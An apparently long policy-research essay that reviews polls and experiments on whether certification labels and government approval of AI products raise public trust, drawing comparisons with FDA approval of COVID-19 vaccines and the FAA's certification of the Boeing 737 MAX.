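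Another difficulty is that the people who want oversight of AI tend not to be the people who trust it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People with more trust in government were more likely to support regulation, including both slower development and bans, while those with more trust in AI companies or the technology were less likely to. People who believed AI is dangerous were also more likely to support regulation, which helps to explain why so many Americans want rules from a government they don't trust. Gallup found a similar split in 2025. Among people who wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development, 30% trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible.

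A government approval would help most with people who doubt the companies but have some confidence in the government. People who already trust AI have little need for an approval, and those who distrust the government have little reason to believe one. According to Pew, 67% of adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, so at most 33% can belong to the group an approval would help most. The real share must be smaller if any of that 33% also trust the companies.

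This estimate may understate how much people would trust government testers. Testing AI is a technical job, so someone who distrusts Congress to handle the political job of regulating it might still believe a government laboratory. More people might trust an independent body with no ties to either party, if it could persuade them that it was independent.

The balance could be different in other countries. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and concluded that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI. Bullock and colleagues cite research from Singapore that linked acceptance of autonomous AI systems to trust in the government to regulate them. Official approval might therefore reassure more people in countries where the state is more trusted. China, which has its own approval rules, would be a good place to test this,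 but only 8.4% of the studies in Biały and colleagues' review dealt with China, compared with 28.3% for the United States.

Surveys across many countries mostly ask about AI in general. In a 25-country survey from spring 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) found more concern than excitement about AI in daily life. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a global finding that fewer than half of respondents trust AI systems at all. Neither result shows whose approval would make people trust AI more.

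### Wording, behaviour and awareness

Small changes in a question can greatly change support for oversight. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared eight versions from its June poll. Support ranged from 59% for the national security tests to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The institute takes this as proof that the majority is robust. Oversight did win every time, but support was lowest for the national security tests, the version closest to what the American government does now.

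The answer options also affect the results. Verasight's 89% support for independent review came from a question with no "not sure" option, so everyone who answered had to support or oppose it. The AI Policy Institute let people say they were unsure, and between 12% and 18% did so on its questions about reviewing and testing models. The 89% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many Americans have thought about third-party testing and want it.

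People's behavior can also differ from what they tell pollsters. About half of American adults (49%) said they used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Gottfried and colleagues, though Pew changed the question slightly in between. Confidence in the companies did not rise over that period. Gina Raimondo's claim that trust speeds adoption may still be true, but adoption can evidently grow without a rise in trust.

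Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often, which gives another way to compare what people say with what they do. Washington AI Network found that only 15% of Americans always check AI answers against another source, so by this measure people trust AI more than they say they do. Among daily users, 34% always check, yet in Gallup's 2025 poll, people who used AI were more likely to say they trusted it (46%, compared with 31% of all adults). The comparison is rough because the 15% may include people who never use AI and have nothing to check. Still, heavy users may say they trust AI while checking its answers more often than other people do.

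Another problem is that most respondents probably don't know that anyone tests AI models. The June 2026 polls by Verasight, Annenberg and the AI Policy Institute did not ask whether people had heard of the American testing centre, which is an office in the Commerce Department. Annenberg found that only 5% of adults had heard nothing about AI, but people can hear about AI without hearing about the centre.

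The AI Policy Institute described the centre, then still called CAISI, in a long paragraph before asking whether Congress should give it a permanent legal basis. Support was 64%, but even with that description 20% were unsure, including 29% of independents. Verasight's poll about a dispute in the news between the government and a well-known company gives a better hint of what people know without help. Asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People probably know even less about routine tests with confidential results.

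Some pollsters deal with low awareness by teaching people first. The University of Maryland gives respondents a briefing on a proposal and arguments for and against it before asking their opinion. Experts from each side review the material. This is a sensible way to find out what an informed public would want from a law, but it is less useful for predicting how users will respond to an approval, because people download chatbots without such a briefing.

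## What certification labels do to trust in AI products

Unlike the polls, experiments can measure whether certification makes people trust a product more. Researchers show people an AI product with or without a certification label, then ask how much they trust it and whether they would use it. In most of these experiments, the label raised trust. Two showed no general effect, and the largest gains were for imaginary products that participants knew almost nothing else about.

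*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reported the first test of this kind. The test used a real label, the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services in general. A company that wants the label asks for an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts checks the auditors' report. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

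The survey covered 302 Swiss adults, matched to the population by age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust each AI from 0 to 100. Then they read about the label and rated the same two systems again, knowing that both had earned it.

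With a label, average trust rose by 9.1 points for high-stakes uses, from 49.4 to 58.5, and by 6.6 points for low-stakes uses, from 66.7 to 73.3. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. The label raised trust more for high-stakes uses, where trust started lower, but people still trusted labeled high-stakes AI less than unlabeled low-stakes AI.

Reactions also varied a lot. The standard deviation of the change in high-stakes trust was 17.9 points, about twice the average gain, so many people's trust in the AI probably barely changed or fell. People sounded more enthusiastic when the survey asked about labels directly. 81% preferred an AI with a label, and 71% said they would be more likely to accept its decisions. Polls that ask people whether they want AI certified may likewise overstate the effect of certification.

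The study's design may exaggerate even the 9-point gain. Everyone rated the same systems before and after reading a description of the label, so people could guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the systems twice without reading about the label, so some of the rise could have come from thinking about the AI for longer. The foundation that owns the label also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though it had no part in the design or analysis.

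Only 55% of survey respondents agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. In 12 interviews that Scharowski and colleagues held before the survey, people noticed that the label didn't show how often the AI was right. One wanted to know whether it was right 99% of the time or 80%, and some worried that omitting this information could lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 thought the label's definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two thought so of its definition of "fair user interaction". A company could therefore meet the label's standard of fairness without being fair in the sense users expected.

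### Seals that made no difference

A year later, however, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only if people trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers registered the plan for their online study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

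This result makes sense because people who rely on a seal are trusting its issuer instead of judging the product themselves. A US government seal might therefore not increase trust among the many Americans who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. But the result doesn't prove that a better-regarded issuer would create more trust. People who trust the issuer may just trust easily, and they might have trusted the AI without a seal.

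Wischnewski and colleagues also found that participants most wanted seals that verify the AI system itself, although they understood this kind least. That is a problem for government testers, who carry out technical examinations of AI systems.

Another experiment, with 436 participants, compared seals with explanations of how an AI system works. *Explained or Certified?*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the seal's effect on trust as 0.00. The explanations helped people understand the system, both by their own account and on a factual test.

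Some disclosures can even lower trust. Schilke (2026), who studies how people react when someone admits to using AI, cites earlier research suggesting that the admission can reduce trust in that person. This suggests that openness can also reduce trust in a company, although admitting to AI use differs from showing a certificate because it gives no information about the AI's quality.

### Larger gains from a "trustworthy AI" label

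The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned people to see a product with or without a label, so nobody rated the same product before and after seeing a label. This avoids the main weakness of the Swiss survey.

In the first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Half saw a label for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation of what it meant. On scales from 1 to 7, the label raised people's intention to use MyJob by 1.1 points, trust in the system's competence by 0.95, and trust in its goodwill and honesty by 0.84.

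Scores on the scale for goodwill and honesty, which included statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", rose almost as much as scores on the scale for competence. This is surprising because an outside test gives very little evidence of goodwill. People seem to have inferred more from the label than an audit could show.

The second experiment used the same scenario with 232 people. It added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. The plain label raised intention to use by 2.2 points and trust in competence by 2.1. The detailed label raised them by 2.5 and 2.6 points.

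These effects are very large for a logo and a short explanation, and they are hard to reconcile with the first experiment. Both experiments used the same plain label, scenario and questions, yet the label raised trust in competence more than twice as much in the second. The researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young and lived in Germany. The two experiments are decent evidence that a label can raise trust, but they don't reliably show by how much.

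The third experiment is more reliable. De Almeida and colleagues recruited 846 people, nearly all living in Britain, and aimed to match the British population by gender, age and ethnicity. The imaginary products were MyJob, a system for university admissions, and two that recommended music and television series. This time the detailed label raised intention to use the products by 0.64 points, trust in competence by 0.79 and trust in goodwill and honesty by 0.94.

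The effect was about the same for high and low stakes, although participants agreed that the job and university systems would matter more to them. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat a label as a shortcut and assume that the certifier has already taken the risks into account. If so, people might read a certificate for a medical chatbot much as they read one for a music app, even if the certifier had done no more work on the chatbot than on the app.

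Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger gain for high-stakes systems, possibly because the low-stakes systems in their study started with much higher ratings and had less room to rise. In the British experiment, trust in the unlabelled high-stakes and low-stakes systems was much closer.

### What a label does to products without one

The British experiment also offers the most direct evidence on whether one company's certificate puts pressure on other companies. Everyone rated two products. One group saw a label on only the first product, while the comparison group saw no labels.

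| Average rating (1 to 7) | Group that saw a label | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First product* | | | |
| Trust in competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | +0.79 |
| Trust in goodwill and honesty | 4.69 | 3.75 | +0.94 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | +0.64 |
| *Second product, never labelled* | | | |
| Trust in competence | 3.92 | 4.21 | −0.29 |
| Trust in goodwill and honesty | 3.53 | 3.66 | −0.13 |
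| Intention to use | 3.03 | 3.32 | −0.29 |

The group that saw a label rated the competence of the unlabelled product 0.29 points lower, and their intention to use it was lower by the same amount. Both effects are small, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference in trust in goodwill and honesty was not statistically significant.

The drop in intention to use the unlabelled product was small, but it accounted for about a third of the label's effect on the gap between the two products. In the group that saw a label, the labelled product scored 1.01 points higher than the other. In the comparison group, the same product was 0.08 points ahead without any label, so the label added 0.93 points to the gap. About two thirds of that increase came from higher scores for the labelled product.

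So a certificate can hurt a company that doesn't have one. But participants read that some AI systems have a certification label, and each unlabelled product came with a statement that it "has not received a certification label", which a company would usually not tell its customers. The comparison group read the same statement, so the 0.29 points measure only the extra effect of seeing a labelled product alongside. They don't show what happens when people have to notice a missing label for themselves.

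The effect could also be larger in a real market, because these products weren't rivals. A label on a system for job applications made people think less of a system for university applications. People can compare two chatbots more closely when both do the same job.

The paper describes the unlabelled product as the second one, but according to a note, half of the participants saw the products in the reverse order. If those participants rated the unlabelled product before seeing any label, the average understates the effect on everyone else. However, de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference between the two orders.

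An average rating also can't show how many buyers would insist on a certificate, and that number decides whether a rival has to get one. A fall of 0.29 points could mean that everyone became slightly less keen, or that one person in seven lowered their rating by two points and the rest didn't change theirs. A rival would probably lose more customers in the second case.

### Whether people notice a missing label

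Another experiment suggests that people don't judge a product more harshly for lacking a label unless someone points out that it's missing. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label, like the one on European food packets, that graded the AI's trustworthiness from low to high. Higher grades raised trust, acceptance, intention to use the product and how much money people thought it was worth.

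People rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling grade. Pfeuffer found the same pattern in an earlier study of 102 people that used a data security and privacy label.

Pfeuffer's participants assumed that products without a label were close to average rather than the worst. This counts against the theory that good companies can force bad ones to reveal their quality by publishing their own. A company that expects a low grade would do better with no label, so only companies that expect a good grade would have a reason to apply. A law that made the grades compulsory would remove the advantage of going without a label.

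A pass/fail label makes it even easier for companies to excuse saying nothing about an audit. Pfeuffer points out, as do Scharowski and colleagues, that buyers can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed the audit or never had one. This doubt helps small developers that can't afford an audit, but it also helps any company that failed one and didn't disclose it.

The grades also didn't change what people thought of the brand. If that holds for AI companies, a certificate for one model would do little for its maker's reputation. But Pfeuffer used invented brands, and people may react differently to a company they already know.

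Properly measuring the pressure on rivals would take a more realistic experiment, in which people choose between competing products. Cau (2026), in *New paper in ACM Computer-Human Interaction (CHI) 2026*, describes a study that comes closer to this. It builds on Akerlof's "lemons" theory to examine how people adopt AI when sellers know more than buyers, and how regulation can change the outcome.

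### What happens once people use the product

In the experiments by Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer, people judged an AI product they had never used. Another experiment, with 644 participants, also measured trust after people had used an AI that identifies bacterial infestation. The AI was certified for some participants but not others, and its reliability varied too.

According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study, people initially trusted the certified system more than the uncertified one (average scores of 3.53 and 3.19) and were less vigilant with it (3.67 and 3.87). After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected trust or vigilance. The system's reliability had the strongest influence on both.

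The drop in vigilance saves users effort, but in Bashir and colleagues' model, users' occasional checks help keep developers careful. A certificate that makes people less watchful could therefore remove some of the pressure for safety it was meant to add. That would do no harm if the certifier's checks were good enough to replace the users', but a lenient certifier would leave users less protected than before.

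A certificate also made people feel more let down when a system was unreliable, and this disappointment reduced their trust. A company with an unreliable product might therefore gain customers from a certificate at first and then lose their trust faster. This risk is much smaller for a company with a reliable product.

The certificate did have one lasting benefit. When the system was unreliable, people who knew it was certified followed its correct advice more often, perhaps because the certificate kept them from dismissing the whole system after a few mistakes. But to use an AI well, people also have to reject its bad advice.

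Experience could replace the certificate in this experiment because people saw how well the system worked. Ordinary use wouldn't expose most of the dangers that government testers look for, so it couldn't confirm or correct an official verdict on them.

Users' experience of a product could still unfairly damage their trust in the verdict. A user might take "government tested" to mean that a chatbot gives good answers, and feel cheated the first time it invents a fact, even though the test didn't cover factual accuracy. This risk seems real, because people in the Swiss interviews understood some of the label's criteria differently from the experts who wrote them. A certifier could reduce the risk by stating on the label what it had tested, such as whether the chatbot helped testers to build a weapon, though users might find such a label odd.

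### Who should issue the label

People's trust in a seal may depend on who issues it. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (published in 2024), Blösser and Weihrauch asked 404 British adults about four types of certifier. Each participant rated how far they would approve of just one type for eight uses of AI, such as reading medical scans, predicting crime and setting insurance prices.

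Average approval on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organization, 4.19 for a commercial auditor, and 4.17 for a company that declared its own AI to be up to standard. The government's lead over the commercial auditor and the company was statistically significant, but its lead over the non-governmental organization was not.

Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain as a hard test for the government because earlier surveys had found trust in government there to be the lowest in Europe. People can evidently distrust a government in general and still prefer it to a business as a certifier of AI.

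The government's lead came from health and safety. For social benefits and financial services, approval didn't differ significantly between the four certifiers. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people see the government as more expert in health and safety because it already regulates them. This may be good news for government testers of frontier models, since cyberattacks and biological weapons seem closer to public safety than to finance.

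People approved of a commercial auditor hardly any more than of a company that certified itself. Blösser and Weihrauch think participants may not have understood that only the auditor comes from outside the company, even though they were shown a video about AI and a written explanation of the certification process. Plans for private certification, such as those of Papakonstantinou and colleagues, would have to make that difference clear to people who haven't seen such material.

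The Swiss survey by Scharowski and colleagues had a similar result. Asked in an open question who should award an AI label, 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organization and 5% a company. In the American polls, independent experts ranked above the government. Wording may explain some of the difference, because the British experiment didn't offer "independent experts" as a type of certifier. But the Swiss respondents could name anyone, and about half still chose the government, so attitudes to the state probably differ as well.

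People can also approve of a certifier without trusting the products it certifies. The British participants never saw a certified product, so their answers don't show how much a government label would raise trust compared with a private one.

OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* reports on interviews about certification with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups preferred independent certifiers, but lay users viewed certification more favourably than experts did. Experts wanted certifiers to recheck a system when its developer updates it, while lay users preferred a yearly check.

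The experts' answer suits AI better because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. A certificate for the old model provides little evidence about the new one. With yearly checks, users could rely for months on a certificate for a model they no longer use. The three-year Swiss label, with two audits in that time, would leave even longer gaps.

### Why the results conflict

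The best explanation for the conflicting results is that the experiments gave people very different amounts of information about the certifier and the product.

In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the label came with a paragraph explaining that a specialized foundation had awarded it, that a panel of experts had checked the product, and that the criteria came from the European Commission's expert group. Participants had little reason to doubt this. Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal worked only if people trusted its issuer, and the paragraph could have created that trust. The second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues fits this explanation, since a label that listed its requirements did better than a plain one.

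If this is right, the experiments with the largest gains tested the explanation as much as the label. A small badge in the corner of a chatbot's window would probably increase trust less. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the label was new to participants and that they didn't check how participants understood it.

A label's effect also depends on what else people know about the product. Participants knew MyJob only from a short description, so a label was bound to affect their trust a lot. In the experiment on bacterial infestation, the certificate no longer directly affected trust once people had seen the AI at work. The experiment that found an effect of 0.00 also studied explanations of how the AI worked, which may have given some participants another way to judge it.

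Differences in method probably explain less. The Swiss survey's before-and-after design should have inflated its result, yet its gain of 9 points out of 100 looks modest beside the gains that de Almeida and colleagues found by comparing separate groups. In their third experiment, the gain in trust in competence was 0.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to about 13 points out of 100.

### Approval of a chatbot by a real government body

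None of these experiments tested what happens when a named government body approves a general-purpose chatbot. The products were mostly imaginary systems with a single task, such as sorting job applications or recommending music. The labels came from foundations, unnamed institutions or "the government" in general.

Blösser and Weihrauch removed the names of real organizations after a pilot study because participants might already have opinions about them. That made sense for comparing types of certifier, but opinions about a body like CAISSI are a large part of the question. If they differ by party, a government label could raise trust among one party's supporters and lower it among the other's, with little change in the average.

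Except for Pfeuffer's grades, the labels also announced that a product had met a standard, which CAISSI and AISI never do. To match the present arrangement, researchers would have to tell people that a government body had tested a chatbot, but not tell them the result. They could then compare this group with people told that the chatbot had passed and people told nothing about a test. If the first two groups trusted the chatbot equally, people would be treating the test itself as a pass.

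Such an experiment would need to include people who already use chatbots. In the study of bacterial infestation, a certificate mattered most before people had any experience with the system. A government label might therefore increase trust more among people who have never tried a chatbot than among those who use one every day.

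## Whether the public believed official approvals of other products

Real approvals come from agencies that people already have opinions about, whereas few of the labels in those experiments did. In 2020 and 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and vaccines may be used, ruled on COVID-19 vaccines while the public was divided. A few years earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that was later involved in two crashes.

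### Emergency authorization and full approval

The FDA normally clears a vaccine through full approval, but in an emergency it can authorize one sooner if it reasonably believes that the vaccine may work. It authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines this way in December 2020, and fully approved the Pfizer vaccine on 23 August 2021.

In *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020) measured how much this difference mattered to people. In July 2020, before any vaccine was available, 1,971 American adults looked at five pairs of imaginary vaccines and chose one or neither from each pair. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the vaccines to estimate the effect of each.

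| Change in the imaginary vaccine | Change in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| 90% effective instead of 50% | +16 points |
| From China instead of the United States | −13 points |
| Recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention instead of President Trump | +9 points |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 points |
| Protection for five years instead of one | +5 points |
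| Emergency authorization instead of full approval | −3 points |

When people rated each vaccine separately, 57% were willing to take a fully approved one and 55% were willing to take one with emergency authorization. The type of approval therefore had a small effect.

The experiment's design probably makes approval look less important than it is. Participants already knew how well each vaccine worked and how often it caused severe harm, which is most of what people would otherwise infer from an approval. Every vaccine also had some form of FDA clearance, so the 3 points measure the difference between stronger and weaker clearance. Chatbot users don't have comparable figures on effectiveness and harm, so an approval could tell them more. But the experiment also suggests that clear facts about a product can matter more than the wording of its official status, which supports publishing test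 results.

### Elections and endorsers

The timing of an approval can matter more than its type. *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows* (Cummings, 2020) describes two survey experiments that Scott Bokemper of Yale and his colleagues ran before the November 2020 presidential election. In the first, people considered a vaccine approved a week before the election, a week after it, or in mid-December. People were 4.2 percentage points less likely to say they would get vaccinated within three months if the approval came a week before the election rather than a week after. Among Democrats, the likelihood fell by 8.2 points, or a quarter. Moving the approval from November to December added 1.7 points.

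A two-week difference in the date therefore had a larger negative effect than the difference between full approval and emergency authorization did in the study by Kreps and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured slightly different things, but people seem to have read the date as evidence about why the FDA had acted.

Americans had some reason to doubt the FDA's approvals in 2020. According to a commentary in Fortune (2020), the FDA had promoted a plasma treatment with a claim about lives saved, and the researchers whose study it cited complained that it had "grossly misrepresented" their data. The commentary also cited a September 2020 poll by the Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), a health research organization, in which 62% of Americans expected the FDA to give in to political pressure and clear a vaccine too early.

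Bokemper's second experiment kept the date fixed and varied who praised or criticized the vaccine. Support from Anthony Fauci, a leading government expert on infectious diseases, made people 14.1 points more willing to take it than support from President Trump did. Trump's support raised Republicans' confidence about as much as Fauci's did, but sharply lowered Democrats' confidence. Support from Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, mainly affected Democrats.

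That experiment compared Fauci with Trump, so it can't show whether Fauci attracted people or Trump put them off. *Endorsements vs. information* included a control group that saw no endorsement, so the two effects can be measured separately. In October 2020, Trump's endorsement lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 9 points, and Fauci's raised it by 5.5. The gap of nearly 15 points is close to Bokemper's, and Trump's endorsement accounts for most of it. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the drop caused by Trump's.

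The studies differ on whether Fauci appealed equally to both parties. *Endorsements vs. information* found no difference, while Bokemper and his colleagues found an effect four times larger among Democrats. Bokemper's team compared Fauci supporting a vaccine with Fauci opposing it, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies suggest that a scientist is a safer choice than a politician to announce a government verdict. Bokemper's team also found that Trump and Pelosi both supporting the vaccine, instead of contradicting each other, had a third to a half the effect of Fauci's endorsement. Agreement between the parties therefore helps, though it may be hard to arrange.

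Real attitudes moved in a similar way to these answers about imaginary announcements. Carpenter (2024) examined daily news reports, social media and two large surveys from 2020, and found that vaccine hesitancy rose abruptly from late August to early October. The plausible triggers he identified all involved the FDA and electoral politics. Hesitancy rose mainly among people who had initially trusted government and vaccines the most. The University of Washington's *Timing of COVID-19 Vaccine Approval and Endorsement by Public Figures* (2021), a summary of Bokemper's study, also notes that people with high confidence in vaccines were especially sensitive to the political context.

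Government approval of an AI product depends on people who have some confidence in the government. If the vaccine results carry over to AI, many of these people would not trust an approval they suspected was politically motivated. In the vaccine case, people who already distrusted the government had less confidence to lose. The American testing centre faces this risk because it sits inside a department run by a political appointee.

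### What happened after full approval

In the spring and summer of 2021, many unvaccinated Americans told pollsters that they were waiting for full approval. In June, KFF (2021) found that 31% of unvaccinated adults, and about half of those who wanted to "wait and see", said they would be more likely to get a vaccine if the FDA fully approved one. In a poll by the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, 39% of unvaccinated adults ranked FDA approval first or second on a list of things that would influence their decision.

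The approval came on 23 August. *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Bailey and Wilson, 2022) compared vaccinations over the next 17 days with a forecast based on the earlier American trend and on vaccinations in Britain. The comparison ended the day before President Biden announced new vaccination requirements, to keep those from affecting the result. Americans received about 6.2 million first doses, 16% fewer than the forecast of 7.4 million. But 6.1 million people completed their course, 77% more than forecast, and total vaccinations exceeded the forecast by 36%.

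First doses are the better measure of whether approval persuaded doubters. The two doses were normally three or four weeks apart, so nearly everyone who had a second dose in those 17 days had started before the approval. Approval may have encouraged some of them to finish, as Bailey and Wilson suggest, but they weren't the people who had told pollsters they were waiting.

Demand could have slowed for reasons other than approval, and the forecast rests on only 30 days of earlier data, from a summer when the Delta variant was driving people to get vaccinated, so we can't conclude that approval put people off. Bailey and Wilson also suggest that some people delayed getting a different manufacturer's vaccine to reconsider their options. Still, first doses didn't jump, as they should have if a large part of that 31% had been waiting for FDA approval.

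A research letter by Aaron Scherer of the University of Iowa and his colleagues also reported that FDA approval of a COVID-19 vaccine "had little immediate impact on vaccination intentions", according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Did FDA approval impact COVID-19 vaccine acceptance?* In their online poll, which ran until 9 September, only 19 people reported a first dose after the approval, while 468 were still hesitant or resistant. Among adults vaccinated since June, 15% told KFF (2021) that the approval was a major reason for getting vaccinated, and 2% said it was the main reason. The rise in Delta cases was a major reason for 39%, and reports of local hospitals filling up were a major reason for 38%.

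The figures of 15% and 2% are probably too low, because KFF asked only people vaccinated in August or September about approval but calculated the percentages from everyone vaccinated since June. Even so, the figures for approval would have to be several times higher to match those for Delta.

### Why the polls were wrong

One explanation is that many people hadn't been following the FDA's decisions. In June 2021, 32% of adults knew that the vaccines had only emergency authorization, 21% thought the FDA had already fully approved them, and 45% weren't sure. KFF concluded that "FDA approval" probably stood for general worries about safety. Full approval wouldn't remove a worry about side effects.

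Yet the 31% figure was almost the same (32%) among unvaccinated people who did know about the emergency authorization, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Scherer and his colleagues suggest two others. People may have given pollsters a reason that sounded respectable, or they may have asked for more evidence once they got what they had wanted. Morning Consult's *Despite Full Approval of Pfizer’s COVID-19 Shot, 3 in 5 Vaccine Holdouts* (2021), a poll taken just after the approval, fits either explanation. Half of unvaccinated adults said the lack of approval had influenced their decision, but 61% still said they were unlikely to get vaccinated in the next month.

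The approval also came late. About two thirds of adults had already had a dose, so it could persuade only those who had turned down a free vaccine for months. And they learned little from it, since millions of people had already taken the same product. An approval issued before release would reach people who hadn't yet decided, and might have more effect. An AI approval issued now would fall between these two cases, because many Americans already use chatbots.

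Some evidence is more favourable to the FDA. KCRW's *The Share Of U.S. Adults Willing To Get Vaccinated Ticks Up* described a poll taken after the approval, in which vaccine refusal had fallen by more than ten points in the South and the West. But the Delta wave had hit those regions particularly hard, and KCRW reported that it was unclear how much the approval had contributed to the drop.

Approval could also have increased vaccination through employers. KFF's *How Full FDA Approval Could Spur Vaccination* argued that it would give employers cover to require vaccination. The share of workers whose employer required it rose from 9% in June to 19% in September, and 19% of recently vaccinated adults gave an employer's requirement as a major reason. These figures don't show how many employers acted because of the approval and how many because of the Delta variant. But the effect is plausible,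 because an employer can cite an official approval to defend a requirement, even to staff who don't find the approval convincing. Supporters of AI testing expect banks and government buyers to play a similar role.

The requirements had to be strict to work. Among unvaccinated workers, 34% said they would probably get vaccinated if their job depended on it. When KFF asked about a requirement that allowed weekly testing instead, only 12% chose the vaccine. A purchasing rule for AI might likewise be less effective if companies could meet it with a self-assessment.

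### The Boeing 737 MAX

Many people doubted the approval of the vaccines before they had evidence against it, but the approval of the 737 MAX was wrong. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after six minutes, killing 157. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft for 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported.

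Congress requires the FAA to run a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, under which it hands part of the certification to manufacturers. Some of Boeing's employees therefore checked Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf. Critics told Good Morning America that this created a conflict of interest.

Investigators focused on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight control software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

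Part of the reason was how Boeing described the software. According to Good Morning America, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said in preliminary findings in March 2020 that Boeing had failed to class MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Its main themes included production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and conflicts of interest among the people who represented the FAA inside Boeing. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but the Inspector General's separate audit supports its central point, that the FAA approved a system it didn't understand.

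Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". Anyone who relies on a certificate runs the risk that the checkers followed every rule and still missed a danger that the rules don't cover or that the maker described as routine.

Delegation to the maker is attractive in both aviation and AI because the maker has the staff and knows the product. AI testers also depend on the developer for access and information. The MAX case suggests that the weakest point may be the developer's account of what has changed. If a company could get a lighter test by presenting a new ability as a minor update, even a competent and honest tester might never examine the part that mattered. Private auditors would face the same problem unless they could inspect the company's internal records, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

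### Recovering from a failed approval

The end of the grounding shows that regulators were satisfied with the aircraft, but it is weak evidence of what passengers thought. The MAX returned in late 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel, so it is hard to tell from bookings in those months whether people feared the aircraft. Passengers also tend to choose a flight by its route, time and price, and someone who boards a MAX without knowing it hasn't decided to trust the FAA again. Low fares on MAX flights would be equally hard to interpret, because airlines were discounting other flights too.

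Fixing the aircraft also took less time than fixing the system that had approved it. In February 2021, a few months after the grounding ended, the Inspector General concluded that "much work remains" on the FAA's certification guidance and processes, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Passengers on the corrected MAX had good reason to think that investigators had found its main flaw, but less reason to trust the FAA's approval of the next new aircraft. An AI tester that missed a serious danger would likewise have to show how it had changed its methods, because fixing one model does not show that the tester would catch a danger in the next.

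The vaccine surveys give more direct evidence about whether confidence recovers. Carpenter found that after hesitancy spiked in autumn 2020, Asian Americans regained their confidence in the vaccines but Black Americans didn't. An average across the public can therefore hide a lasting loss of confidence in one group.

Bad news about an issuer can also change how people read its mark. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) studied this with web seals, the badges websites display to show that an outside body has checked their security or privacy. In an online experiment, 757 Americans looked at the website of an imaginary storage service, MyCloudDrive, which carried a "Trusted Cloud" seal. Four of the five groups then read a magazine article about the seal. Depending on the group, the article described the seal as reliable or unreliable, and its issuer as credible or not.

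People who read that both the seal and its issuer were sound were less sceptical than the three groups whose article faulted one or both. When the article questioned the issuer's competence and honesty, people rated the seal as unreliable even if the article said it was reliable. People may therefore distrust a seal with a good testing method if they hear that the tester is biased.

People who mistrusted the issuer were also more likely to mistrust the company, MyCloudDrive, and to think it was using the seal to manipulate them. Lins and colleagues call this a "boomerang effect". It would give a careful AI company a reason to avoid a discredited tester, even one whose approval was easy to get.

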